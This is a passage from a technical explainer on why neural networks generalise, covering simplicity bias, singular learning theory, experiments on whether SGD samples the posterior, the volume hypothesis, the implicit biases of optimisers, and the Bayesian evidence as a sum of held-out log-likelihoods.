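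This is informative only if the network's description is short compared with those of the functions. There must also be many more weight settings than functions, or the functions' probabilities could hardly differ. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that ordinary networks meet both conditions.

The bound only limits how probable a function can be, so a simple function may still be improbable. The network that begins by adding up its input bits never copies the first bit, although few functions are simpler. Even a uniform prior over the 2¹²⁸ functions satisfies the bound. The bound shows that complex functions can't have high probability, but only measurement can show whether simple functions are more probable.

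No program can compute K(f) for every string, so researchers use stand-ins. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried five:

- *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, their main measure, counts the new patterns that a compression algorithm meets as it reads the 128 bits.
- *Entropy* depends only on the share of ones in the string.
- *Boolean complexity* is the number of operations in a shortened logical formula for the function.
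- *Generalisation complexity* measures how often the output changes when one or two input bits flip.
- The *critical sample ratio* is the share of inputs for which flipping some single bit changes the output.

The probability of a function fell as its complexity rose, whichever of these complexity measures was used. Entropy is the crudest measure, since the string 010101… has maximum entropy, with as many ones as zeros, but is obviously simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues compared only target functions with maximum entropy, the errors of trained networks still rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity.

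### Many weight settings for one simple function

The bias comes from redundancy, as in the device with 64 settings, 16 of which copied the first bit. The smallest real case is a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. With seven inputs and no constant term, it computes "always 0" whenever all seven weights are negative, whatever their sizes. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this is 1/2⁷ = 1/128. Mingard and colleagues recount a proof from an earlier paper that every possible number of ones in the output string is equally likely for such a perceptron. So all the functions with 64 ones have a combined probability of 1/128, the same as "always 0" alone. The earlier paper also proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks the bias towards unbalanced outputs grows with each added layer.

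A complex function needs many weights to take values that fit together, so it occupies a smaller part of weight space. Training can still find such values, as the random-label experiment showed.

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures redundancy in models with continuous weights. In a region of weight space around a good setting, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, staying within ε means staying within a distance of about √ε, so that direction adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. If the loss rises only with the fourth power, because the network partly compensates for the change, the direction adds 1/4. An ordinary statistical model with d weights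 that all matter has λ = d/2, and a redundant network can have a much smaller λ.

With n training examples, the likelihood suppresses weights whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the best. The region's share of the posterior is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is the loss per example at its best setting. Minus the logarithm of this is the *free energy*:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

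The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Suppose one region has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss 0.01 lower per example. With 10,000 examples, the second region's better fit lowers its free energy by 100 relative to the first, but its larger λ raises it by about 368, so the simpler region has more posterior probability. With 100,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 1,000 and the larger λ raises it by about 461, so the more accurate region has more.

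λ is not just K(f) under another name. It depends on the distribution of the data, and it rewards tolerance of errors, so a longer program that still works after small changes to its code may have a lower λ than a shorter but more fragile one. The formula also describes Bayesian posteriors for large n, and so doesn't settle where gradient descent ends up.

### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

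A prior can make each simple function far more probable than each complex one and still produce complex functions nearly all the time, because there are so many more of them. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias, the probability of getting some function of complexity K is

P(K) ∝ 2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

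When α = 1, the two factors cancel, and a random draw is equally likely to have any complexity K. P(K) grows exponentially with K for any smaller α.

This matters for learning because complex functions can fit the training data by chance. In an idealised version of the seven-bit problem, complexities run from 0 to 127, the true function has complexity 20, and the training set contains 64 of the 128 outputs. A function unrelated to the true one matches all 64 with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so functions that fit by chance make up about that share of the prior.

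| Strength α | Simplest function compared with the most complex | Prior on the true function | Prior on chance fits | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10³⁸ times as probable | 2⁻²⁷ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | True function, about 10¹¹ times |
| 0.5 | about 10¹⁹ times as probable | 2⁻⁷⁵ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | Chance fits, about 2,500 times |
| 0 | equally probable | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | Chance fits, about 10¹⁹ times |

The middle row is the surprising one. Most people would call a preference of 10¹⁹ to 1 an overwhelming simplicity bias, and yet the learner with that preference almost never finds the true function. (The table flatters all three learners, since it leaves out functions that are nearly right.)

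### Varying the bias with tanh networks

The 2018 work showed that networks have a simplicity bias and that they generalise, but not that the bias causes the generalisation. ReLU networks keep nearly the same bias however large their initial weights are, so nobody could weaken it to see how generalisation changed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to weaken it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the paper that reported the seven-bit experiment described earlier.

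They replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. If the initial weights are small, the signals from two different inputs become more alike with every layer, which physicists call the ordered regime. In the chaotic regime, the weights are large enough that the units act almost like switches, and the signals become less alike as they pass through the network. In the 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues derive the extreme case of the chaotic regime, in which the width, the depth and the spread of the weights are all infinite. The outputs on different inputs are then independent coin tosses, so all 2¹²⁸ functions are equally probable.

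The experiments used networks with ten layers of 40 units and initial weights whose spread, σ_w, ranged from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, P(f) looked much like that of a ReLU network, and P(K) was nearly flat, as if α were close to 1. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and P(K) was weighted heavily towards complex functions.

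Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 made many more test errors. Its solutions were usually more complex than the target, while the other network's most common solution was usually simpler than the target. The gap in test errors narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

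A further experiment put a hard limit on complexity by discarding every solution above it. A learner that chose at random among the remaining functions that fit made more errors as the limit rose. For the network with σ_w = 1, raising the limit above the target's complexity hardly mattered. It could have reached more complex functions, but in 10,000 attempts it found none with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70. The network with σ_w = 8 found none below about 70. A strong enough soft bias can therefore have the same effect as a hard limit.

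Changing σ_w may also affect how gradient descent moves, and this could explain the errors without any prior. The best evidence against that explanation is a prediction that Mingard and colleagues made without training anything. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 10% and m is 64, that is about 0.1%. For each complexity K, they averaged this quantity over the five functions closest to the target, and multiplied it by the P(K) that they had measured from random weights:

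P(K | data) ∝ P(K) · average of (1 − ε)^m

The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the data. Their product predicted how complex the trained networks' solutions would be for both values of σ_w, several targets and several training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five changed the predictions little. This is good evidence that the prior, rather than a side effect of large weights, accounts for most of the difference. However, the test is coarse because it groups functions by complexity, and two distributions can give each group the same total probability but divide it differently among the functions inside. The test also covers only one small problem, so whether trained networks follow P(f) elsewhere needs separate evidence.

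On images, Mingard and colleagues could check only the direction of the effect, because the likelihoods needed for a prediction were too hard to compute. They trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test errors rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. For the digits, random networks with a larger σ_w also produced more complex functions, as measured by the critical sample ratio.

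### Architectures that favour complexity

Not all neural networks favour simple functions, as tanh networks with large weights show. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that each architecture favours a characteristic level of complexity, which need not be low. They took random-weight networks with two input numbers, drew each network's output over a grid as a greyscale picture, and measured how much fine detail the picture contained and how well it compressed.

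ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-curve units, the pictures became much more intricate with larger weights or more layers. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Layer width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, whose random functions looked like white noise. They report that this network was practically useless as a learner.

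They found the same pattern in untrained GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Versions with random weights produced repetitive, compressible sequences of tokens. Replacing the original activation functions with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, while ReLUs made them simpler. Most of their other experiments used small models.

These findings are compatible with the bound. Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of typical draws, which corresponds to P(K), while the bound limits the probability of individual functions. At σ_w = 8, a tanh network gives individual simple functions much more probability than individual complex ones, but still mostly produces complex functions. Teney and colleagues refute the broader claim that neural networks in general tend to compute simple functions. They think researchers kept ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation partly because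 these components suit the simple patterns common in real data.

A preference for low complexity is a handicap when the true function is complex. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers between 0 and 15, take the remainder after division by M, and say whether it was at most M/2. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the answer alternates faster as the sum grows, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other units learned all three versions once their signals were scaled up enough. Others failed at every scale, so matching the complexity of the target is not sufficient.

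### Simple in which language?

Muhlstein objects that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*: changing from one universal language to another changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. This constant matters little for very long strings, but the truth table of a seven-bit function is only 128 bits long, and the constant may be larger than that.

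The claim that an untrained network favours simple functions has content only if we measure complexity independently of the network. If we treated the network itself as the language and called a function simple when P(f) is high, the bias would be true by definition, even for a network in the chaotic regime. It therefore matters that different stand-ins for complexity agree. Lempel-Ziv complexity, formula size and sensitivity to flipped bits are quite different ideas, but they rank small Boolean functions in similar ways. In 2023, Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison for image datasets.

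Even for Boolean functions, the stand-ins for program length can differ from it. The parity function, which returns 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, can be written in one line of code. But flipping any bit changes its output, so it has the highest possible critical sample ratio. Mingard and colleagues report that networks can do worse than guessing on it. The networks in these experiments seem to favour functions whose output is stable when the input changes slightly, a property that many, but not all, functions with short programs have.

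### When the simpler function is the wrong one

The simpler of two functions that fit the training data equally well may still be wrong. Mingard and colleagues recount Pedro Domingos's argument that there is no reason in advance to expect the simpler one to predict better. They accept this, and rely on the data being structured. They also separate the question of why networks generalise at all from the question of how to make them generalise better, and treat cases where the simpler function is wrong as part of the second.

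Teney and colleagues paired pictures of handwritten digits with bands of colour. In the training data, the digit and the strength of the colour each gave the right answer. Networks with a low preferred complexity relied on the colour. As Teney and colleagues scaled up the signals, the networks relied more on the digit, but past a certain point accuracy on the digits fell again.

Because of such cases, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have resisted engineers for decades, and uses a deliberately small network to detect whether a dataset contains a shortcut. More data of the same kind would not remove the problem, because the colour rule and the digit rule would still fit it equally well.

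## Does the optimiser add a bias of its own?

An untrained network favours some functions over others. The optimiser then changes every weight, and researchers disagree about how much of that preference survives. Some think the optimiser roughly samples the architecture's posterior, ending at each function that fits the data about as often as Guess and Check would. Others think it selects atypical solutions, which fill little of the weight space but do better on new inputs. Either view can be right for linear models, because gradient descent samples the posterior exactly only if the starting variances match the step sizes, but only experiments can show which is right for ordinary networks.

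If the first view is right, researchers can learn which functions training tends to produce by studying random networks and ignoring the optimiser.

### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent), Mingard and colleagues estimated both probabilities for the same functions. They counted two functions as the same if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions. In the main experiment, they used 10,000 MNIST images to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each labelling of the test images came up.

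Guess and Check would take far too long with 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior from the Gaussian process that the network would become if its layers were infinitely wide. They drew a million samples from it. SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. In both cases, a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability. The two estimates of a labelling's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is close given that the average labelling has a posterior probability of 10⁻³⁰. The estimates were also correlated for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (a dataset of clothing pictures), for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of SGD, including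 Adam.

The Gaussian process is the weakest part of this evidence. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers for this reason, and cite earlier work in which the approximation matched the prior of finite networks. But their samples also come from a posterior that treats the labels, −1 and 1, as target values for the output, whereas Guess and Check accepts any output with the correct sign. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation, and the match was looser.

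The figure of 10³⁰ also makes the agreement look more impressive than it is. Mingard and colleagues report that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the error rates of single images predict how often several errors occur together. Two methods that tend to mislabel the same images will therefore also agree about whole labellings. The agreement is still a real finding, but it amounts to matching about 100 error rates.

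The match weakened when they gave 20% of the training images random labels. SGD's error rose to 13.4%, against 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The labellings that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of SGD's results. Mingard and colleagues suggest that with clean labels, the regions of weight space that correspond to different functions vary so much in size that almost any search will end in the largest ones. Wrong labels reduce these differences, so other influences on the search begin to matter.

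Optimiser settings also affected test error with clean labels. With Adam and cross-entropy, the test error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512, even though all the networks fitted their training data perfectly. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is fair given that the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data can span hundreds of orders of magnitude, but most engineers would care about an error rate that more than doubles.

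### Guess and Check on real images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They tried Guess and Check itself on finite networks, along with a search method that uses no gradients. With few training examples, both reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's. An earlier paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had found similar evidence. It compared 13 training methods on one image network, and all of them generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well. Chiang and colleagues' explanation, which became known as the *volume hypothesis*, is that weights that generalise well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data.

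Guess and Check is practical only for tiny datasets. A function that assigned two labels at random would match 16 examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion, so Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples when they repeated the experiments. In one test, they collected 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' work, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, compared with 82.8% for Guess and Check. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check scored about the same as before.

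Multiplying all the weights in one layer of such a network by ten multiplies the output by ten but changes none of the predicted labels. The scale of the weights therefore does not affect Guess and Check, which depends only on the labels, but it does affect SGD, which depends on the loss. If the weights are large, the loss and its gradient are almost zero as soon as the labels are right, and training virtually stops. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared Guess and Check with SGD runs that ended too early.

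The same property makes it hard to compare two networks at equal loss, because rescaling a network changes its loss without changing its predictions. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms before computing the loss. Peleg and Hein instead divided it by the steepest slope of the output they found on the data, which is more closely related to an image's distance from the boundary between the classes. At a fixed loss, Guess and Check does better with wider networks under the first normalisation but worse under the second. Using their own normalisation, Peleg and Hein also compared Guess and Check with SGD after one pass through the data, when the two methods had comparable losses. SGD still had better test accuracy at the same loss.

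Their most telling experiment started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted every training image. Further training still improved test accuracy in almost all cases, and the results looked like those of ordinary SGD runs. So with very little data, SGD moves away from typical posterior samples even when it starts at one. This is strong evidence against the claim that SGD is equivalent to Guess and Check. It doesn't show that the architecture is unimportant, though, since guessing weights at random until the network classified 16 images correctly still gave 82.8% test accuracy, where chance is 50%.

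Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Increasing the width improved SGD but made almost no difference to Guess and Check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Increasing the depth made Guess and Check worse, and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so they attribute that harm to the architecture. Deep networks are known to do well with more data, so Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

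### A model simple enough for proofs

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied width and depth in a model they could prove theorems about. The task is to recover a low-rank table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. As in Razin and Cohen's example, the model represents the table as a product of matrices.

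Their first theorem states that Guess and Check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. As with the uniform prior on three-bit functions, the measured part contains no information about the rest, because the entries of the table become independent draws from a bell curve in a very wide model with random weights. For a bell-curve prior over the weights, the advantage over a random draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Gradient descent provably does well in some of these cases. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, this was the first proof that Guess and Check can be worse than gradient descent.

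The second theorem is that Guess and Check improves with depth. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to a table of rank one. If the true table also has rank one, nearly every draw that fits the measurements is close to the true table, and the probability of a poor result falls in proportion to one over the depth. Experiments on five-by-five tables with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems.

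These results depend on a favourable set-up. The theorem on depth assumes that the true table has rank one, which deep products favour, and that the model has no nonlinear steps. The theorem on width fixes how closely the model must fit the data, and doesn't rule out that Guess and Check would do well under a stricter requirement. The guarantee for gradient descent applies to two-layer linear models with tiny starting weights, whose variance must shrink faster than the thirteenth power of the width grows. In the experiments, Guess and Check drew from a much broader distribution than gradient descent did, so the comparison changes the starting distribution as well as the search method. Still, the proofs show that the optimiser matters in some cases but not in others.

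### Estimating volumes without guessing

Guess and Check can't be used on datasets of realistic size, but physicists have methods for estimating how many states of a system have a rare property. They call the logarithm of that number, or of the corresponding volume, the *entropy*. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the idea to a small network that separated points on a spiral. Badly overfitted solutions existed, but they filled so little of the weight space that training was unlikely to find them.

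Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to networks with up to a million weights. They treated each weight as a particle moving along a line and used simulations from molecular physics to estimate how much volume belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. In the 2026 version, they report that at low training loss, the states that fill most of the volume generally perform better on test data than those SGD reaches. The advantage was larger in narrower networks. This supports the volume hypothesis and implies that the optimiser's own bias can make generalisation worse. One possible example is *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later, if at all. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, gradient-based optimisers can get trapped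 in solutions that don't generalise, much as a liquid that cools too fast sets as glass.

Peleg and Hein's results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very small datasets and Yang and colleagues much larger ones, so they tested sizes in between. They used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Such a network has a finite number of possible weight settings, so volume is a count of those settings.

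The quantity to estimate is g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. In the imaginary device with 64 settings, 19 fit the six training examples. If copying the first bit is the true rule, 16 of these get both unseen inputs right, two get one right, and one gets neither right. A network with 75,958 binary weights has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings, far too many to list. Pakman and colleagues therefore used the *Wang-Landau algorithm*, which works as follows:

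1. The program sets every estimate g(A, Q) to 1, starts with random weights and a factor f of about 2.718, and keeps a tally of how often it visits each pair (A, Q).
2. It flips a few weights, usually between three and nine, and computes the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. It accepts the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise it keeps the old weights.
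4. It multiplies the estimate for the current pair by f and adds one to that pair's tally.
5. When the tally is nearly even across all pairs, it clears the tally, replaces f with its square root and continues from step 2. It stops when f is almost exactly 1.

At first, the program mostly visits pairs with many settings. As their estimates grow, step 3 makes the program less likely to return to them. Suppose the estimates for the device were already correct. The program would always accept a move from the pair with 16 settings to the pair with two, but would accept the reverse move only one time in eight. Random flips lead to the pair with 16 settings eight times as often, because it has eight times as many settings. The two effects cancel, so the program spends equal time at both pairs. Even visits are therefore a sign that the estimates are in the right proportions.

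To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several copies of the program on overlapping ranges of accuracy, swapped weights between them, and joined the resulting curves. They covered only the six highest training accuracies and a ten-point range of test accuracies around the peak. The score for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. The number of such settings falls so steeply on either side of this accuracy that one picked at random would almost certainly score close to it.

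The table gives their test accuracies in percent. Each cell lists random sampling first, then gradient descent on the whole training set at once, then gradient descent on small batches. Both kinds of gradient descent used Adam and a technique for training binary weights.

| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
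| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

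For the base network on MNIST, the advantage of whole-set gradient descent falls from 30.2 points with 30 examples to 13.5 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that typical fitting networks catch up with more data, which would reconcile the earlier results.

All twelve gaps narrow between 30 and 300 examples, but four widen again between 300 and 600. These are both gaps for the deeper network on MNIST, and the small-batch gaps for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. None of the twelve gaps closes, and the smallest at 600 examples is 5.4 points.

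Gaps in percentage points also tend to shrink simply because both methods' accuracy is approaching 100%. With more data, the ratio of their error rates rises for all three networks on MNIST but falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. For the base network on MNIST, the error rate of random sampling is 1.7 times that of whole-set gradient descent with 30 examples (71.5% against 41.3%) and 2.2 times with 600 (25.0% against 11.5%). So whether the optimiser matters less with more data depends partly on how one measures the difference.

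The experiments are also small. The largest network had about 152,000 weights, all of them binary, and no training set had more than 600 images. Pakman and colleagues say that they did not aim to model large-scale training directly. They propose a reasonable way to reconcile the two earlier findings, but nobody has yet followed one kind of network from Peleg and Hein's regime to Yang and colleagues'. The effect of width is also unsettled. Random sampling did slightly better with the wider network in five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein found almost no effect and Alexander and colleagues proved a harmful effect in their model.

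Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) offer a reason why the amount of data should matter in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and other datasets, then estimated how much of the weight space around each network also had a low loss on a small fraction of the data. Networks trained on all the data also fitted the small fraction and generalised far better than networks trained on it alone, but the low-loss regions around them were much smaller. The best solutions are therefore rare when there is little data. More data shrinks the regions around poor solutions faster than those around good ones, so the good regions become relatively large. Fan and colleagues found exceptions in a spiral problem and in modular arithmetic, and their method underestimates the true volumes.

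Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as the basic explanation. Whether a set of weights generalises well depends on the true function, so the network and its training data alone cannot guarantee that good solutions fill most of the space. In their view, the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias when the data happen to be simple.

### Maximum margins

In some cases an optimiser's bias is known exactly. Suppose a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly. The cross-entropy loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so gradient descent never stops. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights. A correctly classified example with an output of 5 has a gradient about 150 times as large as one with an output of 10, so the examples closest to the boundary soon determine that direction. Peleg and Hein cite a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues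 that training converges to the boundary with the *maximum margin*, the one farthest from its nearest training example.

An example with two weights shows how this differs from a posterior sample. If the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both belong to the positive class, any pair of positive weights fits. Guess and Check with a bell-curve prior picks a weight direction uniformly between 0° and 90°, while gradient descent approaches 45° from every start. For the new input (2, −1), the output is positive when the angle is below about 63°, so Guess and Check predicts the positive class about 70% of the time and gradient descent eventually always does. If that class is correct, gradient descent looks much better, but most posterior samples make the same prediction. So when SGD beats a single posterior sample, it may have found the middle of the posterior instead of having a different prior.

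However, maximum margin is not itself a prior, because the data can affect its result in ways other than determining which functions fit the labels. Replacing the input (0, 1) with (0, 3) does not change which weights fit the labels, so Guess and Check behaves as before. But gradient descent now approaches the direction (3, 1), and its prediction for the input (1, −2) changes from negative to positive.

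The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Peleg and Hein saw something similar in their networks. When they trained with SGD, wider networks had larger margins and higher test accuracy. With Guess and Check, the margins grew only slightly with width and accuracy stayed the same.

### Adam, Muon and the shape of a step

Different optimisers can reach different solutions from the same gradients. For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix of weights starts at zero and is trained on a single example, which requires twice the top-left weight, plus the top-right, plus the bottom-left, plus twice the bottom-right, to equal 60. The gradient is always a multiple of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

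Gradient descent moves the weights in those proportions. Adam's separate scaling of each weight's step cancels the factor of two, so all four weights move equally. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, rescales the gradient matrix so that all its *singular values* are equal. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions. They are 3 and 1 here, and making them equal leaves only the two diagonal entries. If the steps shrink towards the end, all three optimisers fit the example exactly:

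| Optimiser | Top row | Bottom row | Sum of squares | Largest entry | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 12, 6 | 6, 12 | 360 | 12 | 18 |
| Adam | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 400 | 10 | 20 |
| Muon | 15, 0 | 0, 15 | 450 | 15 | 15 |

Each optimiser has found the exact fit that is smallest by a different measure. Gradient descent has minimised the sum of squared weights, Adam the largest weight, and Muon the largest singular value. All three fits have zero training loss, but their predictions are 6, 10 and 0 respectively for a new input that uses only the top-right weight.

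Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the field has judged optimisers too much by their speed and too little by the kind of solution they produce. They want researchers to design optimisers for the properties the trained network should have, as they already do with architectures. The example above shows that this is possible in principle, but the optimiser's effect in a deep network could be larger or smaller than in that example. Mingard and colleagues found a modest effect in their networks. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta. The two pairs differed noticeably from each other, but all four distributions correlated well with the estimated posterior.

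The size of the steps introduces another bias. If the loss near a minimum rises as (s/2)w², where w is the distance from the minimum, one step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. When s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. So gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can't settle in a minimum whose curvature s is above 20. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer "Flatter" Solutions* describes research in which such instabilities push training towards flatter minima. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) prove that for networks with two layers of weights, the benefit of this kind of bias depends on the geometry of the data.

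This rules out some weight settings completely. Unlike the hard bias of an architecture, the exclusion isn't fixed in advance, because the curvature depends on the training data. It also may not exclude any functions. Mingard and colleagues cite a result by Dinh and others that in ReLU networks, rescaling the layers can change several standard measures of flatness without changing the function.

The randomness of small batches can also favour large regions. In the small models of *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018), SGD found minima with higher entropy than gradient descent did, whether gradient descent ran without noise or with noise equally strong in all directions. At the same training error, the SGD minima had lower test error. The volume hypothesis is therefore compatible with a bias in the optimiser, which may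 favour large regions more strongly than random sampling would.

### Data order and random seeds

A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data. The solution that plain gradient descent reaches on a linear model doesn't either, if training runs to an exact fit. Suppose a model has three weights that start at zero, and two training examples with inputs (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) and a target of 12 for both. Gradient descent ends at (4, 4, 4) whether it processes the examples together or in turn. With a different update rule, the order can change the solution.

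A version of Adam with no memory of past gradients moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount. When it processes both examples together, all three weights move equally and it ends at (4, 4, 4). When it processes them in turn, the first example moves only the first two weights and the second moves only the last two. Repeated passes with shrinking steps then lead to (3, 6, 3). Both results fit the data exactly, but they predict 4 and 6 for the input (0, 1, 0). In a larger dataset, shuffling determines which examples share a batch, so the order of the data can affect the trained model even after convergence. Standard Adam averages gradients over many batches, which probably makes the effect smaller in practice.

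Results that vary with the *random seed*, the number that determines both the starting weights and the shuffling, are compatible with an implicit prior, because samples from a posterior vary too. Mingard and colleagues' million runs produced hundreds of different labellings, and they tested whether these came up in the proportions the posterior predicts. Variation between seeds is a problem for the Bayesian reading only when the proportions are wrong, as in Razin and Cohen's table, where the sign of a determinant at the start of training determines whether the missing entry goes to infinity.

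Variation between random seeds makes experiments on optimisers harder to interpret. With 300 MNIST examples, Pakman and colleagues report 83.2 ± 0.8% for the base network with gradient descent on the whole training set, but 78.3 ± 8.0% with small batches. The small-batch spread is wider than the 4.9-point difference between the averages, so a single pair of runs could easily rank the two methods in the wrong order.

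## How can held-out likelihood compare two implicit priors?

Random sampling can estimate a network's prior P(f) only for small problems, and the optimiser's bias has an exact formula only in special cases. It is much easier to train a network on part of a dataset and read off the probability it gives to the next example. These probabilities are enough to score an implicit prior without writing it down.

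### The evidence as a running total

The marginal likelihood P(D), the denominator of Bayes' rule, is also called the *evidence*. It is the probability a prior gives to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior's hypotheses. In the three-bit example, the uniform prior gave the six training outputs a probability of 4/256, or 1/64, and the biased prior gave them 19/64. Someone who had considered the two priors equally plausible should now favour the biased one by 19 to 1. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes comparing evidence as the Bayesian way to choose between inductive biases, usually by picking the model with the highest evidence.

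The evidence is also a record of predictions. As before, a Bayesian predicts each observation yᵢ by averaging over the current posterior:

P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) = Σ P(yᵢ | f) · P(f | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Bayes' rule says that the posterior on the right equals P(y₁…yᵢ₋₁ | f) · P(f) / P(y₁…yᵢ₋₁). Substituting this and adding up over f gives

P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) = P(y₁…yᵢ) / P(y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Multiplying these fractions for all n observations cancels each numerator against the next denominator and leaves P(y₁…yₙ), which is the evidence. In logarithms,

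log P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)
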